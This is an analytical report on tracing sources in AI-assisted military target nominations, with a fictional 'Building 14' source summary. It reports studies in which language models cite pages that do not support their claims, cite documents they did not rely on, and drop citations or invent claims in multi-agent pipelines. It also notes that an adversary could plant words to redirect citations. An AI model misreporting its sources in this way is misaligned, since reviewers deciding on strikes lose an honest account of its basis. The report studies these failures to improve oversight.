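Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference between an accurate citation and a faithful one with a question about the capital of Germany. A model may have learned during training that the answer is Berlin, and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is accurate but not faithful, because the model did not get its answer from the document. A reviewer can use an accurate citation to check the claim, but the citation must also be faithful for the reviewer to know whether withdrawing the document would change the model's conclusion.

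AI models often cite pages that do not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using web-search agents. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to relevant pages. The cited pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. A reviewer who opened a link and saw a page about the right subject could easily assume that the claim was sound.

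More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of search and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links remained just as good. The researchers suggest that the models confused facts from different sources when they had too much material to combine. This would be a particular concern for software that draws on more than a hundred feeds.

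A language model judged the claims strictly, counting uncertain cases as unsupported, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. A citation at the end of a passage also applied to earlier sentences that had none, though it may not always have been meant to cover them.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on a 2025 benchmark ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark based on real users' requests, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. These scores depend heavily on the tasks and the marking, and newer models may do better. Even at 94 per cent accuracy, 1,000 nominations with five citations each would contain about 300 inaccurate citations.

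### How citations get lost between programs

A nomination may pass through several programs before a reviewer sees it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied this problem in three open-source research systems where some language-model agents search and take notes and another assembles the report. They sampled sentences from 20 tasks and compared each with the material the agent had received. An error could be an invented claim, a missing or incomplete citation, or reliance on material that had already lost its citation.

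Agents that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made the fewest errors, with rates between 0.9 and 14.9 per cent. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the error rate rose to 62 per cent when an agent summarised all the documents from a search, and to 71 per cent when another agent wrote notes from the results. About 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that assembled the reports. Most of that agent's errors involved citations, but about 31 per cent were invented claims.

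The results are somewhat uncertain because the automated checker agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76 per cent of 50 test sentences, but they can still inform the design of fusion software. Hirsch and colleagues told the final agent to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about five percentage points without making the reports worse. A targeting system could similarly pass on the original sentence from the human report rather than a summary of a summary.

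Editing can also remove sources, which is a risk whenever an analyst uses AI to reformat findings, as with the report on the Chinese ship. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) measured what happened when research agents revised their own work. After one agent, Sonar DR, reviewed its drafts, 68 per cent of the new reports had no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations. Storing citations separately from the prose would be safer, because a program could then check that none had disappeared.

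### Does the model rely on the sources it cites?

Researchers cannot establish faithfulness just by comparing a claim with its source. Wallat and colleagues tried to test it by taking short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, adding them to other documents, and asking the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases (116 out of 936) when the document was otherwise unrelated to the question, 57 per cent when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

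In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added comparison runs without the planted text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

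Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the planted words moved 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of the citations to relevant documents the model had not previously cited. On a fourth set, based on web pages, they moved 2.9 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully overall, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

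The comparison runs showed that if a model has already cited a document for one sentence, it will probably cite it somewhere in the next answer too, whether or not anyone has altered the document. Researchers who count all of these citations as evidence of unfaithfulness can get rates of 80 or 90 per cent that mean very little.

A reasonable objection to the planting test is also that the added words give the altered document some connection to the claim, so the citation is not wholly irrelevant. The test measures how easily a few words can redirect a citation, which is not quite the same as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The result is still worrying for targeting, because an adversary could plant suitable words in public sources.

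van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran it once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal calculations between the runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The part of the calculation that represented the answer itself was not among the most important.

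A model that works this way might cite the human report only because it mentions Building 14, even if the workshop label came from the database entry. But the experiment used short questions with one-fact answers, and none of these faithfulness tests covered the strongest current models. It is unclear how often those models make the same mistake.

A system can log which records it supplied to the model, and ordinary software can check that a quoted sentence appears in one of them, so developers do not have to depend on the model's own account of its sources. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic offers a citation tool that points to exact character positions in a source. Such a tool would take a reviewer straight to the relevant passage, but it would not prove that the model had relied on it.

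### Breaks in the chain

Tracing fails at the most basic level when a record arrives without information about its origin. Software can assign the social media post an identifier and record when it arrived, but neither reveals that the author was repeating the human source. To establish that, someone has to compare the wording, identify the author or ask the collector. Even a perfect log of the fusion program would still show h and s as separate records, just as it would have for the forged Niger documents and the earlier reports based on them.

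Secrecy can also stop a reviewer from tracing a nomination to its sources. Suppose a reviewer needs a secret clearance to read i, p and d, and a top secret clearance to read the human report, h, while s is public. A reviewer can check a route only if cleared to read every record in it. Someone with only a secret clearance could therefore check ip but neither of the routes that depend on h. This is a serious limitation if the image shows only a roof and most of the case for the nomination comes from h.

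The system could still show that reviewer some of the structure. It might display h as "one restricted human source, five months old" and use the same code wherever that person's information appears. The reviewer could then see that two records came from the same source without learning who it was. Agencies might object that even this reveals too much, because someone could compare reports with the same code and narrow down the source's identity. Alternatively, a person with full access could check for shared origins and pass on only the result.

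Records can also change after a decision. Investigators need to know what a database contained when the reviewer approved a target, so the system has to save a dated copy of each entry or keep every earlier version. It should do the same for rules, models and prompts. Otherwise, rerunning the case may produce a different answer, and investigators won't be able to tell whether the data or the software caused the change.

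Keeping all this takes time and storage. Slides from Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* give an overhead of about 30 per cent for a data-sharing system called ORCHESTRA. ProvSQL leaves where-provenance off by default because it adds work to every query. The problem is greater for continuous feeds such as drone video. Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* that detailed provenance in streaming systems can grow faster than the data itself.

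Keeping links for nominations alone would take far less storage. If 1,000 nominations a day each had links to 50 records, and each link took 200 bytes, the links would need only 10 megabytes a day. The saved images and video would need much more. But nobody knows in advance which footage will lead to a nomination, so the system would have to keep everything for a while and then preserve the parts that led to one.

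### Military systems that keep such records

The best documented example is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), DIA's replacement for the Modernized Integrated Database. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the old database could not meet current needs. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reports that analysts using MARS noticed inconsistent information about two facilities. They traced it to a source error that had spread to hundreds of records, and corrected those records 21 hours faster than they could have with the old database.

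This shows that an intelligence database can help analysts trace a bad source to the records that depend on it. It does not show that MARS can continue the trace into a target nomination produced by another program. It is also a single success story, with no figures for errors that analysts missed.

Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reported that MARS was on track to become fully operational in early 2026 and that DIA would then retire the old database, though the change apparently came too late for Minab.

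Palantir also sells tools for tracing data. In its privacy and governance white paper, Palantir (2024) describes diagrams that show the path of data from its arrival, through each transformation, to the applications that use it. Administrators can attach security markings to individual cells of a table, and the markings stay with the data as it moves through the system. Audit logs can record who took a sensitive action, when, and for what stated reason.

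The paper mainly describes Foundry, a general data platform, but Palantir says the features also exist in some form in its defence platform. Maven's developers therefore probably had access to much of the necessary technology. It is unclear whether they used it to trace individual nominations. If a diagram showed only that a collection of human-source reports feeds a targeting application, a reviewer could not use it to identify which report supports Building 14.

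### What to capture first

Engineers can improve an estimate years later if they still have the inputs, but they cannot recover a date or warning that nobody stored. A military adding provenance to a fusion system should therefore prioritize the last group in this table.

| What is possible | Examples |
|---|---|
| Record exactly | The records and versions that a program read, its routes through written rules, the ratios in a statistical calculation, and the documents supplied to a language model |
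| Estimate only | Each input's influence on a learned model, whether a language model relied on a document it cited, and whether two sources share an origin that neither reveals |
| Capture at the start or risk losing | An image's date and viewing conditions, a collector's doubts about a source, the known origin of copied or purchased data, and the database entry as it stood before the decision |

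## Does source disclosure help readers catch errors?

Showing readers a claim's sources probably helps them catch some errors, but they still miss most. In a 2025 experiment with members of the public, links to sources cut agreement with a language model's wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent, and most participants never opened a link. There is much less public evidence on whether the American sourcing rules made human-written intelligence more accurate. None of the studies below used people who review targets, so applying their results to target nominations takes some guesswork.

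### Did the standards improve intelligence?

ODNI and the agencies grade a sample of finished products against the tradecraft standards in Directive 203. For most standards, evaluators choose one of four grades, from poor to excellent. At ODNI, two evaluators assess each product and discuss their grades, and a third checks the result. ODNI also publishes examples of good work every year and has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards that list the standards.

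Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, a paper for the National Intelligence University, writes that this programme has steadily improved the rigour of analysis. As evidence, he cites a journal article from 2011, four years before ODNI issued the current version of the directive. He also lists ODNI's 2022 briefing to Congress on its reviews, but his link is to an internal government network, and Congress no longer requires such briefings.

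Higher grades would not prove that the analysis had become more accurate. Analysts might be describing their sources better, or they might have learned what evaluators reward. Riehle, in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes two other ways to judge a product, by whether it turned out to be accurate and by whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers all three methods imperfect. For example, a warning that prompts a government to prevent an attack can look inaccurate afterwards.

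In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that intelligence agencies adopted their ideas of good practice from respected insiders without systematically testing them, and that some of these practices may make analysis worse. They present these claims as hypotheses, which give a reason to test the sourcing rules but are not evidence that the rules failed.

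Military commands might not evaluate their analysis at all. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covered one combatant command, Cyber Command, and three intelligence centres of the armed services. The three centres held evaluation boards, but Cyber Command had not held one since March 2020, which its officials attributed to reduced staffing during the pandemic. No Defense Department rule required combatant commands to hold these boards. The department agreed to issue guidance, and Cyber Command planned to resume its boards. All four organisations had also failed to train some new analysts in Directive 203 during the pandemic.

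### Can evaluators agree on what good sourcing looks like?

Readers can learn little about a product from its grades if two people grading it reach very different results. In 2018, Marcoci and colleagues published two experiments on whether people could apply ODNI's grading scale consistently. Participants graded reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of the scale with eight standards.

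They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between reports. A value of 1 means raters agree completely. They treated values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.60 as good.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports after reading the scale for about half an hour. Agreement was poor, at 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first practised on a sample report in small groups for 45 minutes, and agreement rose to 0.61.

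The practice probably helped less than these figures suggest. For the second experiment, the researchers picked the 13 reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt even without practice. The members of each practice group then graded the same report, so they may have agreed partly because they had just discussed their views with each other. The estimate was also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from below zero to 0.89. After practice, raters still disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources.

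A larger study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), gave more precise results. After two hours of training, 15 people with experience of marking essays graded 64 reports over four working days. The researchers then calculated how reliable the scores would be if they averaged several raters' grades.

| Number of raters averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
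| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging helps because one rater's random errors tend to cancel out another's. If a single rater has a reliability of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, which is close to what the researchers measured. But averaging does not remove mistakes that the raters share, so 15 people who all accepted the same outdated database entry would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

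A person who reviews a nomination alone is in the same position as the single rater. When several agencies vet a target, each votes within its own field, so the commander still does not get several independent judgements of the same sources.

The raters also complained that the scale encouraged "box-ticking". One felt that it rewarded reports just for including headings and separating information. Another noticed that a report could get a "fair" grade for stating a probability without explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. An analyst who knew this might leave out a tentative explanation that would have been useful to readers. The standard on sources also covers data and methodologies, so a single grade covers several things that can differ in quality.

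A report's overall grade also depends on how evaluators combine its grades for each standard. The 2018 experiments compared two methods. One added up the points for each standard, with a maximum of three per standard, so a report that described its sources poorly but was excellent on everything else would score 21 out of 24. The other set a minimum for each standard, so the same report would get the lowest possible result. A military that graded nominations by adding up points could therefore give a high mark to a nomination with almost no sourcing.

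Some evidence suggests that the standards measure something worthwhile. After practice, the students' scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings by members of the research team who knew the problems well, compared with 0.29 without practice. These students and essay markers were new to intelligence work. Experienced evaluators might be more consistent, but real intelligence problems are also harder to judge. Neither study tested whether higher-scoring reports were more often correct.

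### Do people use sources when they have them?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI assistant. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

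| What came with the answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so participants found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones when they had no other information.

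Source links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. An explanation made them more likely to accept both. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and links, people accepted it almost as often as when it had neither. If target reviewers react the same way, a language model that wrote a persuasive case for striking Building 14 could cancel out most of the benefit of listing its sources.

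Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the assistant was wrong, only 37 per cent of those who opened a link gave the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of those who ignored the links and 20 per cent of those who had none. People who chose to open links may also have been more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

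Some results suggest that sources can create false confidence. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Part of this increase was justified because more participants answered correctly, but two-thirds were still wrong. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 47 per cent. That drop is worrying for target review, where asking a question is often the best response to a doubtful nomination.

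Contradictions seemed to make people more suspicious. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but included figures that made it about half. Participants accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for consistent ones. The contradictions were unplanned, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a warning that two records conflict might help a reviewer more than a plain list of records.

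The experiment also tested sources under favourable conditions, because the links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. Citations that do not support their claims would presumably help less, and a source that is wrong, like the database entry on Minab, could make a reviewer more confident in a false claim.

How software presents the evidence may also matter. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments with citations that opened a small window showing the analytic steps behind a chatbot's claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either computer code or no explanation. This suggests that people can use a provenance record they can read easily, and that a technically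 complete record in code may not help them much. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed to participants, not what participants would have done about them.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on warnings, explanations and expressions of uncertainty, in which people looked up medical information, solved mazes or answered questions from a law school admission test. These tasks have known answers, so mistakes are easy to count. But nobody in these experiments had years of experience with the subject or had to decide within minutes whether to approve a strike. Experience could make a target reviewer better at spotting a weak source or quicker to dismiss an unwelcome one, as CIA analysts dismissed the warnings about Curveball.

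Developers could also show how uncertain a model is. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a study for the US Department of Energy, discusses how to do this so that analysts trust a model neither too much nor too little. An uncertainty figure would be most useful when the model itself is the likely source of error. A model could show almost no uncertainty that a database lists Building 14 as a workshop, even if the entry were six years out of date.

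### What did senior officials want to know?

The best evidence about officials comes from Britain, where inquiries after the Iraq war also led to new standards for analysts. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should tell senior decision-makers about intelligence that relies on AI. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, carried out the study. It was commissioned by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government.

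The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly in government. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classification system.

The officials examined the AI results much more critically than they normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. All were uneasy about models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm the results. Only a minority asked for more technical detail, and those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion. One of the others said that, knowing so little about AI, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

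This caution does not show that the officials could tell good AI results from bad ones. The exercise did not measure how many errors they caught, and they knew researchers were watching. They sensibly wanted confirmation from sources other than AI, but that confirmation could mislead them if the AI had relied on the same sources, as Maven apparently relied on the old database entry at Minab.

Hughes and colleagues recommended giving information in layers. The main assessment should make sense to someone with no technical knowledge, and a separate annex should describe the system's performance for those who want it. They also proposed that analysts reduce a model's technical measures, such as error rates, to one rating for accuracy and one for consistency, then combine the two into a single rating of statistical confidence.

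A single rating for a model is easy to read, but it would hide problems like the one Building 14 illustrates, because it does not show that two of the model's inputs came from one person. Two models with the same rating could also fail for quite different reasons. The proposal reflects the view that the analyst should weigh the sources and the reader should trust the analyst. One person interviewed said that a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. This division of labour is reasonable if an analyst has weighed the sources, but a machine-fused nomination can reach a reviewer before anyone has done so.

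The study also includes a warning that details about a particular AI tool could lead decision-makers to give its results more weight and neglect other sources. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out tactical and operational decisions, which include most decisions about individual targets. The officials in their exercise had time to discuss a single problem and could question a technical expert in the room.

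### How much time would a reviewer have?

The time available for each nomination depends on the number of nominations, the number of reviewers and how many people have to look at each one. The following example uses invented staffing figures, since the real ones are not public. It assumes that:

- 20 reviewers each spend ten hours a day on nominations
- three of them must look at each nomination: an analyst, a lawyer and an officer
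- the nomination has a 100-word source summary, which takes 50 seconds at a careful 120 words a minute
- opening one source takes another 62 seconds, which is how much longer people took in the 2025 experiment when they opened any links

The 20 reviewers have 12,000 minutes a day between them. If N nominations arrive in a day, each reviewer can spend 12,000 ÷ (3N) minutes on each one.

| Nominations | Time per reviewer | What the reviewer could read |
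|---|---|---|
| 100 in a day | 40 minutes | The summary and all five records, with 34 minutes to spare |
| 1,000 in a day | 4 minutes | The summary and three records, with almost no time to think |
| 5,000 in a day | 48 seconds | Most of the summary |
| 1,000 over 60 days | 4 hours | Everything, with time to search other databases |

The 62 seconds is a rough guide, because a reviewer might need only a few seconds to look at a satellite image of Building 14 but much longer to read an intelligence report or watch drone video.

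At 1,000 nominations a day, reading the summaries would take about 42 of the 200 working hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors it exposes. If 20 of the nominations were wrong and reviewers behaved like the participants in the 2025 experiment, they would approve about 16 of the wrong ones without sources and about 14 with them. Preventing two mistaken strikes would easily justify the time, but these error rates come from people answering trivia questions.

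Reviewers also do not have to divide their time equally among nominations. Suppose that the summaries showed old or conflicting sources for 100 of the 1,000 nominations, and that each reviewer spent 15 minutes on every one. The other 900 would still get 2 minutes and 47 seconds each. A summary can therefore help even a reviewer who rarely opens a source, because it shows which nominations need closer review.

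The last row of the table applies to targets that a military prepares before a war. Reviewers should have enough time to read the sources for these targets, though someone then has to check shortly before the strike whether anything has changed. Reviewers have much less time for targets that software finds during the fighting. If they spend only seconds on each one, as anonymous Israeli officers described, they could not finish reading even a short summary.

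### Is disclosure useful if few people read it?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it works even when reviewers ignore the disclosed sources. People who know that others may check their sources have a reason to choose better ones, and investigators can use the record after a mistake.

The evidence for the first effect is fairly thin. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a team of editors labelled each change to a draft with the Directive 203 standard it related to. According to Bishop, who worked with them, the team thought this could lead analysts to follow the standards more closely, but he gives no measurements. The 2025 research also provides weak evidence that people check sources more when someone is watching. In a small preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT during a video call with a researcher and opened sources in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent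 in the online experiment. But the tasks differed too, so being watched may not explain the gap.

There is better evidence that a source record helps people find and correct errors later, as analysts did with the military database MARS and officials did with the report on the Chinese ship.

Regular audits could be especially effective for software because a program tends to repeat its mistakes. If a fusion program counts one source twice in 10 per cent of its nominations, and auditors examine a random 50 of the day's 1,000, they have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of picking at least one faulty nomination. The raters in *Better Together* spent up to about half an hour on each report, assuming eight-hour days. At that pace, the audit would take about 25 hours of work, less than reading every summary. The auditors would still have to recognise the double counting, and the audit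 may come only after a strike has killed people. Organisations under pressure can also stop checking, as the gap at Cyber Command shows.

Critics can reply that disclosure adds text nobody reads and makes weak nominations look respectable. The higher confidence and fewer questions in the 2025 experiment support this view, as do the complaints about box-ticking. A commander who sees a neat source summary might assume somebody has checked it, just as readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently trusted its familiar format. Software could also generate thousands of summaries that meet every formal requirement without anyone considering whether the sources are independent.

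In the same experiment, however, links reduced errors overall, even though confidence rose. That makes it hard to argue that disclosure does more harm than good when the sources are accurate and readers can use them to check the claim. The critics' case is stronger when the source is wrong or comes with a persuasive explanation.

A military could test this in its own exercises by adding some false nominations and randomly deciding which reviewers see a source summary. It would need to compare how many false nominations each group approved, how many correct ones it rejected and how long it took. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate for false nominations from 78 to 68 per cent, it would need about 300 decisions on false nominations in each group. Thirty reviewers per group could provide these by judging ten false nominations each, though the military would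 need somewhat more decisions because those made by the same person tend to be similar.

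## What would a source summary for a nomination contain?

A good source summary would show a reviewer when someone last saw whatever makes a place a target, how many of the sources are independent, and what nobody has checked. For Building 14, the supposed rocket workshop, this fits into about 120 words. Software could fill in most of the facts from a provenance record, but a person would still have to judge what they mean.

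### Existing proposals

Several people have proposed parts of such a summary, though mostly for intelligence analysis rather than targeting. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, lists what an AI tool must do for an analyst using it to meet two of the standards in Directive 203. The tool must cite its source documents, put their exact words in quotation marks and state its assumptions. It must also separate facts from interpretations. If a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should list those actions, and call them a sign of counter-surveillance only if it can cite a source for that interpretation. By the same rule, software could write that phones stayed near Building 14 overnight, but it would need a source to say that "staff" work there.

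Standard 206-01, the 2024 rules for citing public and commercial information, treats an AI tool as a source. Pangea Research explains this by comparing a model's training data to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to the person's reliability, and its known faults to the person's limitations. Babel Street, a company that sells open-source intelligence software, quotes the standard's own example of a descriptor for generative AI, which gives the platform's name and the prompt but nothing about accuracy.

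benvanroo's opinion post *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* suggests a "staleness" check in which a language model compares a database entry with newer satellite images, news articles and other reports. If they conflict, the target would go back to a person for review. This would complement a source summary, which could tell the reviewer whether the check had run and what it had compared.

None of these proposals is a source summary for a target nomination. This report's version, below, is based on the text of Directive 206, with extra fields for software. It is not an official form.

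### Adapting Directive 206

Directive 206 asks for four things in a source summary statement. Software can supply part of each one:

| Element | What software can state | What an analyst has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | Each record's age, and which details are missing | Whether the source was in a position to know |
| Most important sources | Which records the label depends on | Whether those records concern the building's use or only its existence |
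| Agreement and conflict | Whether records carry different labels or share an identifier | Whether records that agree have an origin in common that nobody recorded |
| Expertise used | Who opened each record | Whether those people know what a rocket workshop looks like |

A summary made only from the middle column could be accurate and still mislead. For Building 14, it could correctly list the newest record as three days old but omit that the record is a picture of a roof.

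### Extra fields for software

A nomination produced by software needs some information that Directive 206 does not specifically require. Each of the following fields would expose a failure that could go unnoticed with the four elements alone.

The summary should give the date of the last observation separately from the date someone last edited the database. At Minab, officers at Central Command reportedly created target coordinates from the outdated database entry without checking current imagery, according to Just Security. The observation date should also show when someone last saw what makes the building a target. Someone saw Building 14's roof three days ago, but the reviewer needs to know when someone last saw rockets there.

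Software may already be able to show some of this. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, platforms like the one reportedly used at Minab can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks. Such a flag is useful only if it is based on the right date.

A source summary would give the number of independent sources after removing copies. This would expose the mistake of counting copies as separate sources, which made the Niger uranium claim look well supported. If a record's origin is unknown, the summary should give a range, because a single number would hide the uncertainty.

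The summary should also identify inputs that a model produced. Otherwise a reviewer may take "image detection" to mean that a person recognised a workshop in a photograph. McMahon points out that even analysts cannot always tell when someone used AI to produce the findings they rely on. Hughes and colleagues warn against labelling every use of AI, because labels for trivial uses would overload the reader, and they recommend guidance on where to draw the line. For a nomination, the rule could be to mention the model if removing its output would remove the label or noticeably weaken the case for it.

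The summary would also contain the model's version and its error rate in similar conditions. According to Just Security, developers designed the early Maven system to deal with car bombs, and such systems could search surveillance video for patterns associated with past attacks. A model that performs well on that task may perform badly in another country or against another kind of target.

The mix of buildings also affects how often a label is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of rocket workshops and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of other buildings. Its developers test it on equal numbers of workshops and other buildings. A command then uses it in a town where one building in 20 is a workshop.

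| | Developers' test | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other buildings | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Workshops flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other buildings flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 5% | 51% |

The detector is equally good in both places, but a reviewer who applied the 5 per cent figure to the town would trust it far too much. The summary should therefore give the share of wrong flags expected in places like the one under review. Commands could estimate this share by checking a sample of past detections.

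Existing programmes, including the accreditation pilot that NGA (2024) announced, could supply some of this information. ODNI requires intelligence agencies to register their AI models and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. It lets officials decide what the register contains, so it is unclear whether the register includes error rates.

The summary would include a field recording who examined each source, which would reveal checks that nobody did because everyone assumed someone else had. For example, a reviewer late in the process may think that the vetting agencies opened the human-source report when they read only the target folder. The field should give people's roles rather than their names and distinguish opening a record from assessing it.

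The field listing unsearched sources might have led reviewers of the Minab site to the 2019 note. According to the Asser Institute, planners can choose which datasets a platform uses for its recommendations, so the software should be able to list the datasets they left out. Because a complete list of unsearched places would be endless, commands could agree on a short list of places where evidence of civilian use is likely to appear, such as online maps, business registers and other agencies' notes, and report any that nobody checked.

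Some of these searches are hard to do by hand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the relevant data is often unstructured and too much for staff to review at the speed of targeting. Palantir's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, has AI tools that can scan such data for signs of civilians. The AI is optional, so a reviewer would need to know whether anyone had used it.

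Finally, the summary should name a finding that would reverse the nomination. Under Directive 203, analysts should already do this for their judgements where appropriate. If CIA analysts had written down beforehand that a blocked route would undermine Curveball's account, they might have found it harder to explain away the wall that blocked it.

Software can calculate which records a label depends on, but someone who knows about workshops has to say what observation would show that a building labeled a workshop is something else.

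### The summary for Building 14

The table below shows the current display beside a 120-word summary. Some details, such as the informant's visit and the detector's version, are new to the fictional case.

| Current display | Source summary |
|---|---|
| Rocket workshop. Five sources. | An informant last saw rocket parts here seven months ago. That is the strongest evidence, but nobody has vetted the informant. The five records have only three or four independent sources: the informant is behind the social media post and perhaps the database entry. The three-day-old image shows only a roof. Detector 4.2 matched it to workshops, but about half its matches in similar towns are wrong. Phones show only that people were nearby. No record contradicts the label. Analysts examined the image and the informant's report, but nobody has traced the database entry or consulted a rocket specialist. Not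 searched: local business registers, online maps and news. Drone video of civilians bringing cars for repair would reverse the nomination. |

Both descriptions are accurate, but a reviewer would probably respond to them differently. The summary points the reviewer to two obvious checks before approving a strike, sending a drone and searching an online map. It also shows that the absence of contradictory records means little, because nobody has looked in the places most likely to contain them.

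The summary has no overall score. A figure such as "70 per cent reliable" would be quicker to read, but it would not show the reviewer whether the weakness was the informant, the detector or the missing searches, which each call for a different response.

### The citations underneath

A reviewer who doubted a statement could open a second layer with a citation for each record. The table leaves out some fields that Directive 206 requires, such as page numbers.

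| Record | Identifier and classification | Date of observation | Date recorded | Descriptor | Examined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | IMG-2217, secret | Three days ago | Three days ago | Clear sky, but no view inside. Label from detector 4.2 | Imagery analyst |
| Phone data | PH-0931, secret | Past two weeks | Yesterday | Accurate to 40 metres. Owners unknown | Nobody |
| Informant's report | HR-5580, top secret | Seven months ago | Five months ago | Says he entered the building once. Not vetted | All-source analyst |
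| Database entry | DB-0062, secret | Unknown | Last reviewed six years ago | No link to an original report | Nobody |
| Social media post | SM-0118, unclassified | None by the author | Four months ago | Repeats the informant's wording, including a misspelt street name | All-source analyst |

The second layer gives the reasons for the statements in the summary. The misspelt street name, for example, lets the reviewer judge how strong the evidence is that the post copies the informant. If phone data is accurate only to 40 metres, the phone might be in the building next door.

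The intelligence agencies already have a technical format for this layer, an ODNI specification for storing source citations in machine-readable XML. ODNI links it to the requirements of Directives 203 and 206. A fusion program that used it could exchange citations with other systems instead of passing on only a label. The specification might need extra fields for the dates of observation and the names of the people who examined each record.

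### Who or what should write it?

An analyst, a template or a language model could produce the summary, and each would fail in a different way.

| Method | Advantage | Main failure | How it might go wrong for Building 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Can judge whether a source was in a position to know | Takes too long, and may copy old wording under pressure | Writes "sources agree" without comparing the post with the informant's report |
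| Template filled from provenance records | Fast and consistent, and cannot make up a date | Knows only what someone recorded | Counts five independent sources because nobody recorded where the post came from |
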